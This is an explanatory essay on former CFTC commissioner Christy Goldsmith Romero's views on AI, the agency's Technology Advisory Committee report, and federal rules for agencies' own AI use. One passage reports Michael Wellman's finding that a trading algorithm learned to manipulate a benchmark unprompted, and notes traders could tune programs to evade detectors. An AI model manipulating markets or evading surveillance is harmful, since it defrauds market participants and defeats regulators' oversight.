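# Christy Goldsmith Romero on regulators' own use of AI and agency capacity

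## Her role at the CFTC and her case for more capable regulators

Christy Goldsmith Romero is an American lawyer and former financial regulator. From March 2022 to May 2025 she sat on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, options and swaps markets. There she took a particular interest in artificial intelligence and sponsored the Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the agency. She argued that to protect markets and customers, financial regulators need to understand the AI that firms use. She said much less about how regulators might use AI themselves.

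The CFTC oversees markets in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, oil or an interest rate. An airline that sells a December ticket in June does not know what fuel will cost in December, but it can use futures to fix the price in June. Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official, gave this example in the Brookings Institution's *The Future of Financial Services Regulation*, a public conversation with Goldsmith Romero on 27 May 2025. The agency's stated mission is to police these markets for fraud, manipulation and other abuses, and to lower the risk that they pose to the wider economy. Its registered entities are the exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers, swap dealers and other firms that it oversees.

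### What one commissioner can decide

The CFTC is designed to have five commissioners from both parties, one of whom, the chairman, runs the agency. The 1996 edition of the governing statute, available on Justia, gives the chairman executive and administrative functions, including appointing and supervising staff. The full commission appoints an executive director, who manages resources, personnel, finance and information technology. The director acts under authority delegated by the chairman, according to the CFTC's description of its offices.

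Goldsmith Romero therefore had a vote on rules and a committee to sponsor, but she did not run the budget, hire the agency's data scientists or choose its software. Her record suggests how far a commissioner can get by persuasion. She led the work on the CFTC's first proposed cyber resilience requirements for brokers and swap-dealing banks. All five commissioners voted for the proposal, but the commission had not made it final when she left. She also wanted a legal definition of "retail customer", so that ordinary people trading derivatives would have protections that hedge funds do not need. She told Klein at the Brookings Institution that Congress, not the commission, would have to write that definition.

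So when she said that regulators must become more capable, she was mostly addressing people with powers that she lacked.

She had held such powers before. After six years at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock and bond markets, she moved to the Treasury. From 2012 she spent a decade there as Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue of 2008. Her office was both a watchdog and a law enforcement agency, with its own agents, investigators and lawyers. The CFTC (2025), in its notice of her departure, credited the office's investigations with criminal charges against 465 defendants and prison sentences for 75 bankers. (The number of bankers varies a little: the Commodity Markets Council's *Christy Goldsmith Romero, CFTC Commissioner* has 74, and she put it at 76 in her *Farewell Remarks By CFTC Commissioner Christy Goldsmith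 Romero* (2025).)

In June 2024 President Biden nominated her to chair the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. Senators questioned her for more than two hours, but the Senate did not vote before the November election and returned the nomination in January 2025. She retired from federal service that May, after 23 years.

### Understanding firms' AI and running AI

"Capacity" can mean two rather different things here, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

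Suppose a broker uses an AI model to decide when customers must post more collateral against their positions. To judge whether the model is safe, a CFTC examiner has to ask what data went into it, how it behaves when prices jump, who approved it and who can switch it off. The examiner needs technical knowledge and access to the broker's records, but the agency doesn't need to own any AI.

If the CFTC ran a model on its own trading data to pick out orders that look like manipulation, it would have plenty of data to work with. Ted Kaouk, the agency's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that it takes in more than 15 billion records a day. But the agency would also need computing power, engineers, and analysts who can tell a real lead from a false alarm. And it would have to answer for the model's mistakes, such as singling out an innocent trader.

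Software that a regulator uses in its own oversight is usually called supervisory technology, or "suptech". Kristin Johnson, who served on the CFTC alongside Goldsmith Romero, explained the term in July 2025 in *Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at George Washington University*. She noted that AI can flag inconsistencies in the data that firms submit, or find patterns that suggest a breach of the rules. She discussed the CFTC's efforts to learn how firms use AI separately from what AI could do for the commission's own supervision, surveillance and enforcement.

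Some of the skills an agency needs to use AI also help it oversee firms that use AI. Someone who has built a surveillance model, for example, will probably ask a broker better questions. Still, an agency can be good at one job and very bad at the other, so an argument for regulators using AI doesn't automatically support their overseeing it. Goldsmith Romero argues mainly for regulators using AI themselves.

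### The argument of November 2023

She set it out in *Remarks of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*, a speech to the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, on 16 November 2023. Most of the speech is about financial stability, and AI comes up fairly late, as one possible threat to it.

In the week of the fifteenth anniversary of the Citigroup rescue, she began by quoting Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's remark that families in the bottom half of the distribution lost decades of wealth gains in the 2008 crisis, while those at the top lost little. She argued that if consumers are going to bear the cost of a crisis, regulators should consider them before it happens rather than during it.

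Regulators cannot see a crisis coming. Timothy Geithner, a former Treasury Secretary, had told Goldsmith Romero's watchdog office that nobody can judge what is systemic until they know the nature of the shock. She concluded that regulators should leave the post-2008 safeguards in place, since they cannot tell which one will matter, and should make sure that firms are managing new risks.

Technology falls under the second duty. She said regulators should keep pace with it, "or the most vulnerable will suffer", without becoming so dazzled that they miss the dangers. AI had long been used in financial services, and she regularly asked registered entities how they were using it. She concluded that regulators must "increase their capacity to understand AI and monitor how AI is being used" in the businesses they regulate.

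The last step of this argument seems hard to dispute, since a supervisor who cannot understand a model can only take the firm's word that it is managing its risks. The claim that slow regulators leave the vulnerable exposed is also plausible, but the examples in the speech do not really establish it for technology. Goldsmith Romero blamed the regional bank failures of 2023 on excessive risk taking and on rules on capital and liquidity that had been weaker since 2018. Her other main example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after she had warned about conflicts of interest among affiliated crypto companies. By her own account, the problem there was that conflicts could go undisclosed and unresolved in an unregulated market. More technical staff at the CFTC would not obviously have changed either outcome.

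In the speech, she also did not specify how many staff or how much money regulators would need, or which skills they should hire for.

### The risks she named

Some of the dangers arise within a single firm. She said of AI models that "data and assumptions matter" but did not elaborate. A common concern is that a model trained on data from calm years may misjudge a market under stress. She also mentioned biased data, and AI that helps people manipulate markets, commit fraud or mount cyberattacks.

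Other risks arise between firms. AI is expensive to develop, so a few developers may end up supplying everyone, which Goldsmith Romero called concentration risk. She also cited a warning from Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, that relying too heavily on a few models could lead to herd behaviour. If many trading firms take their signals from the same model, they may all sell at once and push the price down further than any of them expected.

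I think one can fairly argue on Goldsmith Romero's behalf that regulators need to monitor for herding, because no single firm can see whether other firms are acting the same way.

Each model may pass every test its owner sets, and only someone who knows which firms depend on which suppliers can tell that the models share the same tendency. A regulator that examines firms one at a time, however expertly, would miss this pattern.

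She focused most on governance, meaning who in a firm decides to deploy an AI system and who makes sure it is used responsibly. In the CFTC's markets, she wanted strong governance wherever AI was involved in algorithmic trading, trade settlement, margin calls (demands for more collateral) or collateral management. She also wanted it for investment advice, so that firms would put customers' interests ahead of their own.

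All of this concerns firms' use of AI, as does a request she made two months later in her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2024) to the Technology Advisory Committee on 8 January. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had described an "AI loophole": some laws depend on what a person intended, and an AI system might manipulate a market without anyone intending it. Hiring experts would not close this legal gap. Two senators had introduced a bill to address it at the SEC. Goldsmith Romero said that the CFTC might need comparable authority and urged a subcommittee to look into it.

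### The fraud registry

Her most developed proposal for a new enforcement tool is the National Financial Fraud Registry, a single public record of federal fraud convictions and civil fines. It does not involve AI. She first proposed it in December 2019, while she was still at the bank-rescue watchdog, and revived it twice in 2023. The fullest version is in *Modernizing Investor Protection for the Digital Age* (2023), a speech to state securities regulators on 11 September.

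The idea grew out of a database that her watchdog office had built for itself. To protect defendants' due process rights, the office entered only cases that had ended in a conviction or a civil fine, along with the date. Under the national version, each federal agency would register its own results, and state and local agencies could join. People could look someone up before handing over money. Investigators could spot repeat offenders more easily, and a permanent, searchable entry might deter some fraudsters.

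Such databases already exist. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, runs BrokerCheck. Goldsmith Romero answered this objection in her November speech by saying that most fraudsters are not registered brokers and that consumers do not care which agency brought the case. She conceded in September that the registry would require substantial cooperation between agencies.

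It is a searchable shared list. She did not propose using AI to analyze it, though a regulator could conceivably do so some day.

### What she said about regulators using AI

Her interest in the CFTC's own data goes back to her first year there. In *Looking Out for American Families and Little League Sponsors* (2022), a speech to derivatives lawyers, she said the agency's economists briefed commissioners daily on commodity markets. She wanted to build on this with public "deep dive" studies, starting with oil, natural gas and wheat, to find out whether supply and demand were setting prices or manipulation and excessive speculation were distorting them. She was describing work by economists and did not mention AI.

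Goldsmith Romero's prepared remarks contain only two short passages on AI as a tool for regulators, both from 2023 and about four sentences in total. She may have said more in unscripted discussion.

Goldsmith Romero addressed the CFTC's own use of AI more directly on 18 July 2023, in her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee* (2023). She said that there could be "greater opportunity for the CFTC to benefit from AI" and that, as a long-time enforcement attorney, she thought first of surveillance and data analysis. She also cautioned that human judgment is valuable in this work, so the commission's own use of AI raises the same issues of responsibility as a firm's does.

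The other passage is in the September speech to state regulators. Goldsmith Romero recalled that when she was a young SEC attorney and a share price moved without explanation, she would ask the exchange for a list of who had traded and try to reconstruct what had happened. By 2023 an investigator could start with social media. She thought regulators should have a full set of modern tools, including software for tracing funds and cryptocurrency and "link analysis", which maps connections between people. Last, she said regulators "could also consider AI or other tools" to help establish beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns or controls a company or account) or other links.

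"Could also consider" is a mild recommendation, and neither passage names a system, a cost or anyone who would run it. The July reservation is more interesting because it applies her argument about governance to the regulator itself. If a firm must be able to say who approved a model and who checks its results, the CFTC must be able to do the same when a model helps it decide whom to investigate.

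In her opening remarks at the January 2024 meeting, Goldsmith Romero talked about AI in relation to the firms. Her colleague Johnson discussed supervisory technology and the agency's growing reliance on cloud computing and AI in surveillance, according to the transcript, the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). PYMNTS's *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance* covered the agency's plan to use AI to review registration applications and monitor trading in April 2026. That plan came from a later chairman, Michael Selig, almost a year after she had left.

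## The Technology Advisory Committee and its advice on expertise and staffing

Goldsmith Romero could not hire technologists for the CFTC, but as a committee sponsor she could bring in outside ones to advise it. The Technology Advisory Committee had existed since 1999 but was dormant when she arrived, although the CFTC's *Renewal of the Technology Advisory Committee* (2020) had extended its charter. She revived it in September 2022. In her call for nominations, which the CFTC (2022) published that month, she asked for "independent, expert perspectives" and said the financial industry's views had dominated too many past discussions and left out other voices.

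Goldsmith Romero had to do some persuading to get the AI experts to join. She recalled at the Brookings Institution in May 2025 that many of them did not know what the CFTC was, and that she told them she needed their expertise. When she announced the members in March 2023, she said they could explain both the technology and its effects on markets, according to Kitco's *CFTC appoints crypto execs to its Technology Advisory Committee* (2023).

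At the first meeting, on 22 March 2023, Goldsmith Romero gave a two-paragraph explanation of responsible AI and then said that ChatGPT had written it word for word. She thought it "pretty spot on". The committee met three more times by May 2024, and she put AI on the agenda every time.

### A small budget and a wide remit

The committee cost little to run. The CFTC's *Renewal Charter of the Technology Advisory Committee*, from September 2022, estimated that it would cost about $197,610 a year, including three-fifths of one employee's time. Members received no pay or travel expenses. Their duties were "solely advisory", and only the commission could act on their recommendations.

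The charter let the committee advise on how much the CFTC should invest in technology "to meet its surveillance and enforcement responsibilities". That could have included advice on AI for detecting manipulation and what such a system should cost. In its AI report, the committee barely used this part of its remit.

### The five recommendations

A subcommittee of 13 wrote the report. Its co-chairs were Nicol Turner Lee, a technology policy scholar at Brookings, and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association, the derivatives industry's self-regulatory body. The full committee adopted the report on 2 May 2024 by a vote of 19 to 0, with one abstention, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024). The only criticism in the minutes came from Sunil Cutinho of CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges. He found the report a bit confusing because it did not distinguish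 AI as a field from generative AI, the newer kind that produces text and images.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets*, which the CFTC published the same day, the subcommittee admits that it lacked direct knowledge of which registered entities were using AI. Even when a firm disclosed that it used AI, the subcommittee could not always tell what type it was or what it was for. The recommendations start from that ignorance:

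1. The CFTC should hold a public roundtable, and its staff should ask registered entities what kinds of AI they use and for which parts of their business.
2. It should consider an AI risk management framework for the sector, based on voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This could lead to a proposed rule.
3. It should list the existing rules that apply to AI and look for gaps. Brokers already need policies for supervising and testing automated trading programs, for example, but the rules do not clearly cover biased training data.
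4. It should align its AI policies with those of the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies with an interest in financial stability.
5. It should involve its staff in discussions of AI at home and abroad and, where possible, find extra money to build technical expertise inside the agency.

### What the report says about staff

Under the fifth recommendation, CFTC staff would observe, and possibly take part in, domestic and international discussions. "Budget supplements" would pay for technical expertise, to build a pipeline of AI experts at the agency. The subcommittee hopes for more money for "AI services" and a greater presence at conferences.

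This advice is thin. Going to conferences is an inexpensive way to learn what other regulators are doing, but it won't teach staff to test a margin model. The subcommittee does not say how many experts the CFTC needs, what they would cost or which division should employ them. "AI services" could mean software, contractors or training. The phrase "where possible" is realistic, since Congress sets the agency's budget, but it also makes the recommendation easy to ignore.

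Elsewhere in the committee's report, the subcommittee says it expects the commission to need more skilled staff who can contribute to governance and rulemaking and represent it at AI meetings. It also recommends that federal agencies recruit technologists and train their current staff, citing Daniel Ho of Stanford, who had told a journalist that agencies' existing technology leaders might not have the time or expertise to carry out the White House's new AI requirements. That seems a real danger at a small agency, where the person who knows most about data probably already has other full-time duties.

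The subcommittee seems to have in mind an expert who helps write rules and speaks for the agency. The report barely covers how to find people who could examine a broker's model or build one for the CFTC.

### The CFTC's own tools

The subcommittee warns that, without suitable safeguards, weaknesses in AI tools "within and outside of the CFTC" could erode public trust in financial markets. The introduction repeats the warning and separately lists tools within the CFTC, at regulated firms and exchanges, and at third parties, so the mention of the agency's own tools was deliberate.

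The subcommittee does not say which CFTC tools it means or how they might go wrong. Its appendix of risks covers only registered entities. There, "market surveillance" refers to a compliance task for which a regulated firm might use AI, not to the CFTC's own monitoring.

The most useful passage on regulators' tools draws on Michael Wellman's research. At the January 2024 meeting, he showed a trading strategy that learned by trial and error to manipulate a market benchmark, although its designer had not told it to. The subcommittee adds that regulators could use machine learning to detect manipulation, but manipulators could use the same techniques to avoid detection. Someone who can guess what triggers a detector can train a trading program to stop just short of triggering it.

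If that is right, the CFTC would need someone to keep testing and updating any detection model it bought as traders adapted. This is a better argument for permanent technical staff than anything in the fifth recommendation, though the subcommittee does not make the connection.

### Three versions of the staffing advice

On 10 December 2024 Goldsmith Romero summarized the recommendations in a statement to another CFTC committee. She shortened the fifth to a single line about engaging in AI dialogue and developing the agency's technical expertise, and left out the budget supplements. She also repeated the warning about AI tools and public trust, but omitted the words "within and outside of the CFTC", which had made clear that it covered the agency's own tools.

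This may not mean much, since she was compressing a 65-page report and others had left out the money before her. According to the minutes of the May meeting, Smith described the recommendation as investing in staff training and technical expertise. The opening summary of Turner Lee's Brookings commentary, *Responsible AI use in global financial markets* (2024), covers the roundtable, the NIST framework and alignment with other agencies, but not staffing. The CFTC (2024) mentioned the budget supplements when it announced the report, and quoted Goldsmith Romero praising the committee's work. Still, nobody involved seems to have pushed very hard for the money in public.

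By the time of her Brookings appearance, internal capacity had become a higher priority. (The transcript's cover wrongly gives the date as 1 March 2023. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, has the May date.) She said the experts did not want to "step on the evolution of AI" and thought the CFTC's existing rules probably already covered a good deal of it. They advised the agency to get its "capacity up internally" and start talking to the firms. When she asked about new regulation, they suggested considering governance requirements and the NIST framework.

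This is a fair account of what the report says on regulation. The subcommittee advises the CFTC to consult firms and develop governance standards before it imposes specific AI requirements. The law firm Mintz (2024) emphasized rulemaking more in its summary, and the text supports that too, since the second and third recommendations could both lead to new rules.

Goldsmith Romero went further than the report on staffing. The report's first step is to talk to firms and its last is to build internal capacity "where possible", whereas she put building capacity among the first things the agency should do. The experts may well have told her this in conversation, but she had also been arguing for it herself since 2023.

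Goldsmith Romero had also raised the two ideas for regulation herself. In January 2024 she said that governance requirements were important to consider, and asked the subcommittee to think about recommending best practices such as NIST's. Sixteen months later she presented both as the experts' answers to her question. The experts may have agreed with her on the merits, and they did not adopt all her suggestions. She had also urged them to take up the "AI loophole", but none of the five recommendations proposes a way to close it. Still, because she had suggested ideas that the committee later recommended, its advice is weaker independent support for her views than it sounded at Brookings.

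### Borrowed expertise

Within 20 months of its revival, the committee had produced a long report on AI that the CFTC might have struggled to write with its own staff. Goldsmith Romero also drew on the committee's members for her cyber resilience proposal. The committee's work cost less than $200,000 a year.

Unlike the CFTC's examiners and enforcement lawyers, the committee's members could not demand a broker's records or see confidential trading data. They relied heavily on published sources, including a survey in which 99% of financial services leaders said their firms used AI in some way. That figure does not show whether a given clearinghouse uses a neural network to set margin. Members who worked at exchanges presumably knew more about their own systems, but they had commercial reasons not to discuss them in a public meeting.

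So only the agency's own staff could do much about the committee's main finding, that regulators do not know enough about how firms use AI.

Some members also had a stake in the rules. Francesca Rossi, on the subcommittee, worked for IBM, which sells AI, and Corey Then worked for Circle, which issues a digital currency. The wider committee included executives from CME and ICE, whose exchanges the CFTC regulates, and from Amazon's cloud business. The charter distinguishes between independent experts, who must be free of conflicts of interest, and representatives, who mainly convey an organization's views. The CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee* page lists an "Entity Representing" for 25 of the 29 members, and the other four are professors. Goldsmith Romero had asked for independent voices, but most of the members appear to have been representatives.

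I don't think this discredits the advice. The subcommittee also included Wellman, the law professor Dan Awrey, a Treasury official and Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets, which campaigns for stronger financial regulation. The charter required the committee to pass on any dissenting views with its reports. Members met and voted in public, and anyone could look up their employers. The report's caution about new rules probably suited the industry, but people with no obvious reason to favour the industry also put their names to it.

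### What the CFTC did with the advice

In her December 2024 statement, Goldsmith Romero said that the CFTC was "proceeding with implementing some of these recommendations". She did not say which.

The first recommendation has the clearest activity behind it, because Goldsmith Romero herself regularly asked registered entities about AI. The agency had also requested public comments on AI in January 2024, before the report. The public roundtable does not seem to have taken place. On the third recommendation, CFTC staff issued an advisory in December 2024 reminding registered entities that existing rules apply when they use AI. The subcommittee had this kind of guidance in mind, but the full inventory of rules and gaps has not appeared, and neither has a proposed rule based on the NIST framework. At Brookings, Goldsmith Romero said she would have liked to do "a lot more on AI".

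There is no sign that the budget supplements arrived while she was in office. The nearest equivalent came later, under Michael Selig, when the agency's fiscal 2027 budget proposal requested $11 million more for its Division of Data, according to FedScoop. The division handles data standards and analytics as well as AI development, so it is unclear how much of the money would pay for AI specialists. The request also came after the CFTC's staff had shrunk by about 20% from its fiscal 2024 level, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Powers CFTC Efficiency Gains Amid Staffing Cuts and Market Complexity* (2026).

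The commission renewed the charter of Goldsmith Romero's committee in September 2024, but in January 2026 Selig renamed it the Innovation Advisory Committee and became its sponsor. Markets Media's *Chairman Selig Launches CFTC Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026) reported that the new body would include academics and public interest groups as well as industry. But Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026) reported that the charter members Selig had in mind were company chiefs, including the founder of the prediction market Polymarket and the head of the cryptocurrency firm Gemini.

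An adviser's knowledge stays with the agency only if staff have absorbed it or a later sponsor wants the same advice. The new committee still discusses AI, but the agenda for its first meeting, on 20 August 2026, also included crypto assets and prediction markets, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

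## AI Day, government AI governance and coordination between agencies

The advisory committee gave the CFTC access to experts from outside government. Goldsmith Romero also wanted to use the expertise of other federal agencies, some of which had far more technologists than the CFTC. On 2 May 2024 she devoted much of a committee meeting, which she called "AI Day", to speakers from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury, NIST and an industry group.

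She opened with the case for a "whole of government approach". Goldsmith Romero said it would let the CFTC "leverage existing practices, principles, expertise and resources of other federal agencies" and harmonize its approach with theirs where possible. The first half of this is about economy: a small agency needn't write its own guide to AI risk if NIST already has one. The second half matters more to firms. A large bank may answer to the Fed as a bank and to the CFTC as a swap dealer. If the two regulators define AI differently, or want different proof that someone has tested a model, the bank has to document the same model twice. (The example is not hers.)

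In her November 2023 speech on financial stability, Goldsmith Romero also said that coordination between regulators is especially important when a technology is changing rapidly. She noted that the recent White House order on AI called for such coordination, and that she was already working with fellow regulators and with Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser.

### What the other agencies were doing

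In the CFTC's transcript, Sunayna Tuteja, the Fed's chief innovation officer, gave the fullest account of an agency's own use of AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Fed let its staff try generative AI on Launchpad, an experimental platform with no connection to the Fed's operational systems. Tuteja had built it after hearing that employees needed "89 approvals" to get a cloud account. Employees who had a problem to solve but couldn't code could team up with engineers from an internal talent network. Lawyers and security staff joined each experiment from the first day.

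The Fed was testing generative AI for tasks such as summarizing large datasets, drafting speeches and converting old computer code. Some ideas turned out not to need it, and none had gone into production. Tuteja thought the technology might assist people but was nowhere near ready to work on its own.

Committee member Michael Greenwald asked whether the Fed could find enough talent, which Tuteja listed as an obstacle alongside computing costs and data quality. Justin Slaughter, also a committee member, asked whether other agencies could use Launchpad instead of building their own. Tuteja said the Fed had used it for some supervisory technology work with other central banks but had not shared it widely, and offered to discuss it later.

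That exchange shows a limit to the whole-of-government idea. The CFTC could copy the Fed's practice of involving lawyers early at almost no cost, but using the Fed's platform would require an agreement, security checks and probably some money.

Carole House, the committee's chair, asked how regulators should train their own staff and how they should judge firms that adopt AI. Tuteja replied that public agencies were keeping up with AI better than they had with earlier technologies and told a story about the early internet, but she did not explain how to train an examiner.

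Todd Conklin, the Treasury's chief AI officer, said his department had about 100 AI projects under way and that new models had cut fraudulent payments by hundreds of millions of dollars within a few months. The CFTC may find this hard to repeat. The Treasury sends the payments itself and can often learn later whether one was fraudulent. A trader's intentions are harder to establish, so the CFTC has fewer confirmed examples for a model to learn from.

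Most of Conklin's talk was about firms. The Treasury had interviewed 42 financial and technology companies about AI, cybersecurity and fraud, and all of them cited NIST's framework. But the Treasury found no consistent definition of AI across the financial sector. Conklin wanted regulators and firms to agree on terminology as regulation expanded, which seems necessary for the harmonized rules that Goldsmith Romero had in mind.

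Elham Tabassi of NIST described the institute's guidance rather than any AI it ran. Goldsmith Romero asked why NIST had needed a special framework in 2023, when AI had been around for decades. Tabassi explained that people used to choose which features of the data a system relied on. Deep neural networks learn these features from the data, so it is harder to tell how they reach a result, and the largest models can behave in ways their developers did not foresee.

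In her closing remarks, Goldsmith Romero praised the committee's ideas on interagency cooperation and said the speakers had touched on the same themes as the committee's report. She drew no lessons for any AI that the CFTC might run.

### The CFTC's first chief AI officer

Goldsmith Romero introduced Ted Kaouk, who was in the audience, as the agency's "first chief AI risk officer", and her prepared text uses the same title. The CFTC (2024) had announced the day before that he was its first Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. The slip may mean nothing, though it fits her emphasis on risk. Chairman Rostin Behnam, who appointed Kaouk, stressed what AI could do for the agency's oversight, surveillance and enforcement.

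Kaouk was to lead the CFTC's data and AI strategy while already serving as its chief data officer and head of its Division of Data, the kind of dual role that had worried Daniel Ho. The CFTC (2023) had announced his earlier post the previous December, along with the appointment of its first chief data scientist, John Coughlan, whose job included expanding the agency's use of AI. Behnam was therefore building the CFTC's capacity to use AI while Goldsmith Romero's committee was mostly studying firms.

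She asked Kaouk to raise his hand, but he gave no presentation. The committee heard much about AI at the Fed and the Treasury that afternoon, but almost nothing about AI at the CFTC.

### Firms' duties and the government's values

Goldsmith Romero's governance proposals were for firms. At the January 2024 committee meeting, she said regulators should consider how to hold people and organizations accountable for the AI they put into financial markets. She said governance requirements could stop a firm from "blindly deploying" a model that turns out to be harmful. Accountability also required transparency, in a system's design and after its release, so that people could catch bad results early, she said.

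On cybersecurity, she mentioned the CFTC's proposed rule for banks and brokers in the same statement, then added that the federal government "must also promote its own cyber resilience". She did not add a similar line about AI.

She came closer on AI Day, when she said that responsible AI gives governments as well as other organizations values to follow when they plan, design and deploy AI, and that governance was becoming foundational to the US government. Her statement would cover the CFTC's own systems, as her July 2023 remark on surveillance had. But she did not propose who at the CFTC should approve a model, who should test it, or what a trader could do about a mistake.

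House went a little further at the same meeting. She said she understood the committee's recommendation on the NIST framework to cover registered entities and the CFTC's "own use of AI", but the recommendation Nicol Turner Lee had read out was for a framework "for the sector".

### The NIST framework and a surveillance tool

NIST's framework consists of 72 recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Tabassi said organizations do not need to adopt all of them and should not treat them as a checklist.

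A hypothetical CFTC model for detecting spoofing shows what the functions would involve. In spoofing, a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders and canceling them before they execute. The agency was piloting a tool to detect this in 2024, according to FedScoop's *CFTC wants to transform enforcement work through AI and data ‘marathon’*, but the example here does not describe that tool.

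"Govern" concerns roles and procedures. The CFTC would name an official to approve the model and someone independent to check it, and decide who can switch it off. It would also have to decide whether an enforcement lawyer may open an investigation based on a flag alone.

To "map" the risks, staff would work out where the model will operate and whom it might harm. Honest traders cancel orders all the time as prices move, so a model that works for oil futures may misread a quieter market. An innocent firm flagged by the model might spend heavily on lawyers. NIST also counts the risk of not using AI, in this case the risk of missing spoofers whom no human team would find among billions of records.

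Then staff would "measure" how well the model works. Say it scans a million order patterns in a day, of which 100 are spoofing. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It classifies 99.9% of the patterns correctly but produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Staff would need to repeat the test after launch, because both markets and models change.

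"Manage" means deciding what to do about these results. The CFTC could have an analyst review every flag before anyone contacts a trader. It could also make the model less sensitive and accept that it will miss more spoofers, or stop using the model. Tabassi told the committee that zero risk does not exist and that accepting some risk is occasionally the right choice.

The framework is free to use, and adopting it would save the CFTC from writing its own. The agency would still have to do nearly all the work of applying it, and each of these steps takes the time of people who understand models and markets.

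### The rules for agencies' own AI

NIST's framework is voluntary. The White House sets the rules for agencies' own use of AI, and it has changed them since AI Day.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, led to much of what the AI Day speakers described, including the Treasury's report and four draft documents that NIST released the week of AI Day. It also led to memorandum M-24-10, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued in March 2024. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers the risks of relying on AI to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" an agency's decisions. That would include relying on a model that only suggests whom the CFTC should investigate.

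M-24-10 generally applied to all executive agencies, according to AHIMA's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum* (2024), a summary from a health information association. The memo set minimum safeguards for AI that affects the public's rights or safety, but some of its requirements applied only to certain agencies. Kaouk told FedScoop that the CFTC, as an independent agency, was exempt from some of the duties of larger agencies. It was still bound by the rest, and he said it was voluntarily setting up a data and AI governance board and planning a joint data and AI strategy.

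That September, Kaouk (2024) explained in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* how the agency would comply. AI would inform decisions but not make them. Kaouk's office would review each use of AI, and the agency's lawyers would check that it was legal. For AI that affects people's rights, the CFTC was developing impact assessments, independent evaluations and ways to contest a decision.

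This answers some of the questions Goldsmith Romero left open, but much of it was still planned. Kaouk acknowledged that specific policies were unfinished. The new analytics section had four staff and some contractors, and he listed training in common programming languages among the barriers to using AI.

The CFTC did not expect to use AI in ways that affected rights or safety in fiscal year 2025. Perhaps it reasoned that a spoofing flag only leads an analyst to look more closely. That reasoning holds as long as analysts check the model's flags rather than just pass them along.

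President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, so M-24-10 stayed in place at first. A new order on 23 January required OMB to revise the memorandum, and OMB issued a replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

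M-25-21 still governs agencies' use of AI. It applies to the CFTC because OMB addressed it to all executive departments and agencies, "including independent regulatory agencies". Agencies must have a chief AI officer, an AI strategy and risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, according to *Memo 25-21* (2025), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Some of these duties may not apply in full to an agency as small as the CFTC, since OMB had exempted smaller agencies from some of the earlier ones. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI.

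In December 2025, budget director Russell Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added rules to keep what the administration regards as ideological bias out of the language models that agencies buy. Agencies must get documents from vendors on how they trained and tested a model, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

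Other independent regulators have published plans for complying with M-25-21. The SEC published its plan, *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025), in September 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a plan and a list of its AI uses. The CFTC does not seem to have published a plan. In November 2025 its AI page still cited only M-24-10, seven months after OMB had rescinded that memo. The agency may have been following the new rules without updating its website, but outsiders could not check.

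### Whether coordination can outlast an administration

Goldsmith Romero warned about policy swings in May 2025, the month she left. AI policy had by then already swung away from the Biden administration's approach, which she had supported. In January 2024 she had promised that the committee would "continue to coordinate with the Biden Administration". In her spoken remarks on AI Day, she said the committee had sought to support Biden's efforts on AI, but her published text does not name him.

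Policy on agencies' own use of AI shifted less than the change of president might suggest. Brookings found that the new guidance largely continued the old, although the tone changed. When the White House (2025) announced the April memoranda, federal technology chief Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slowness to adopt AI. The continuity may be partly because OMB had based M-24-10 on two acts of Congress as well as Biden's order, and a president cannot revoke those acts alone. NIST had published its framework nine months before the order, so the framework did not depend on the order.

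Harmonized rules for firms had weaker support, even within the CFTC. On AI Day, Commissioner Summer Mersinger warned against "intervention before investigation" and called for technology-neutral rules. Pham (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham before the Technology Advisory Committee*, preferred to build on existing controls for financial models and algorithmic trading. Pham and Goldsmith Romero perhaps disagreed less than it seems, because Tabassi credited bank regulators' model risk guidance as a source for NIST's framework. A later commission could keep much of the substance without adopting a new AI rule.

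It would have to do so with different people. All five commissioners left during 2025, after which Michael Selig was the only commissioner, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. Selig promised "the minimum effective dose of regulation". Goldsmith Romero's working relationships with Kelly and Tuteja were personal, and no successor was obliged to maintain them. Kaouk's post was more secure because OMB required a chief AI officer under both presidents, and the CFTC's outdated AI page still listed him as the contact in November 2025.

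## The CFTC's adoption of AI with a smaller staff

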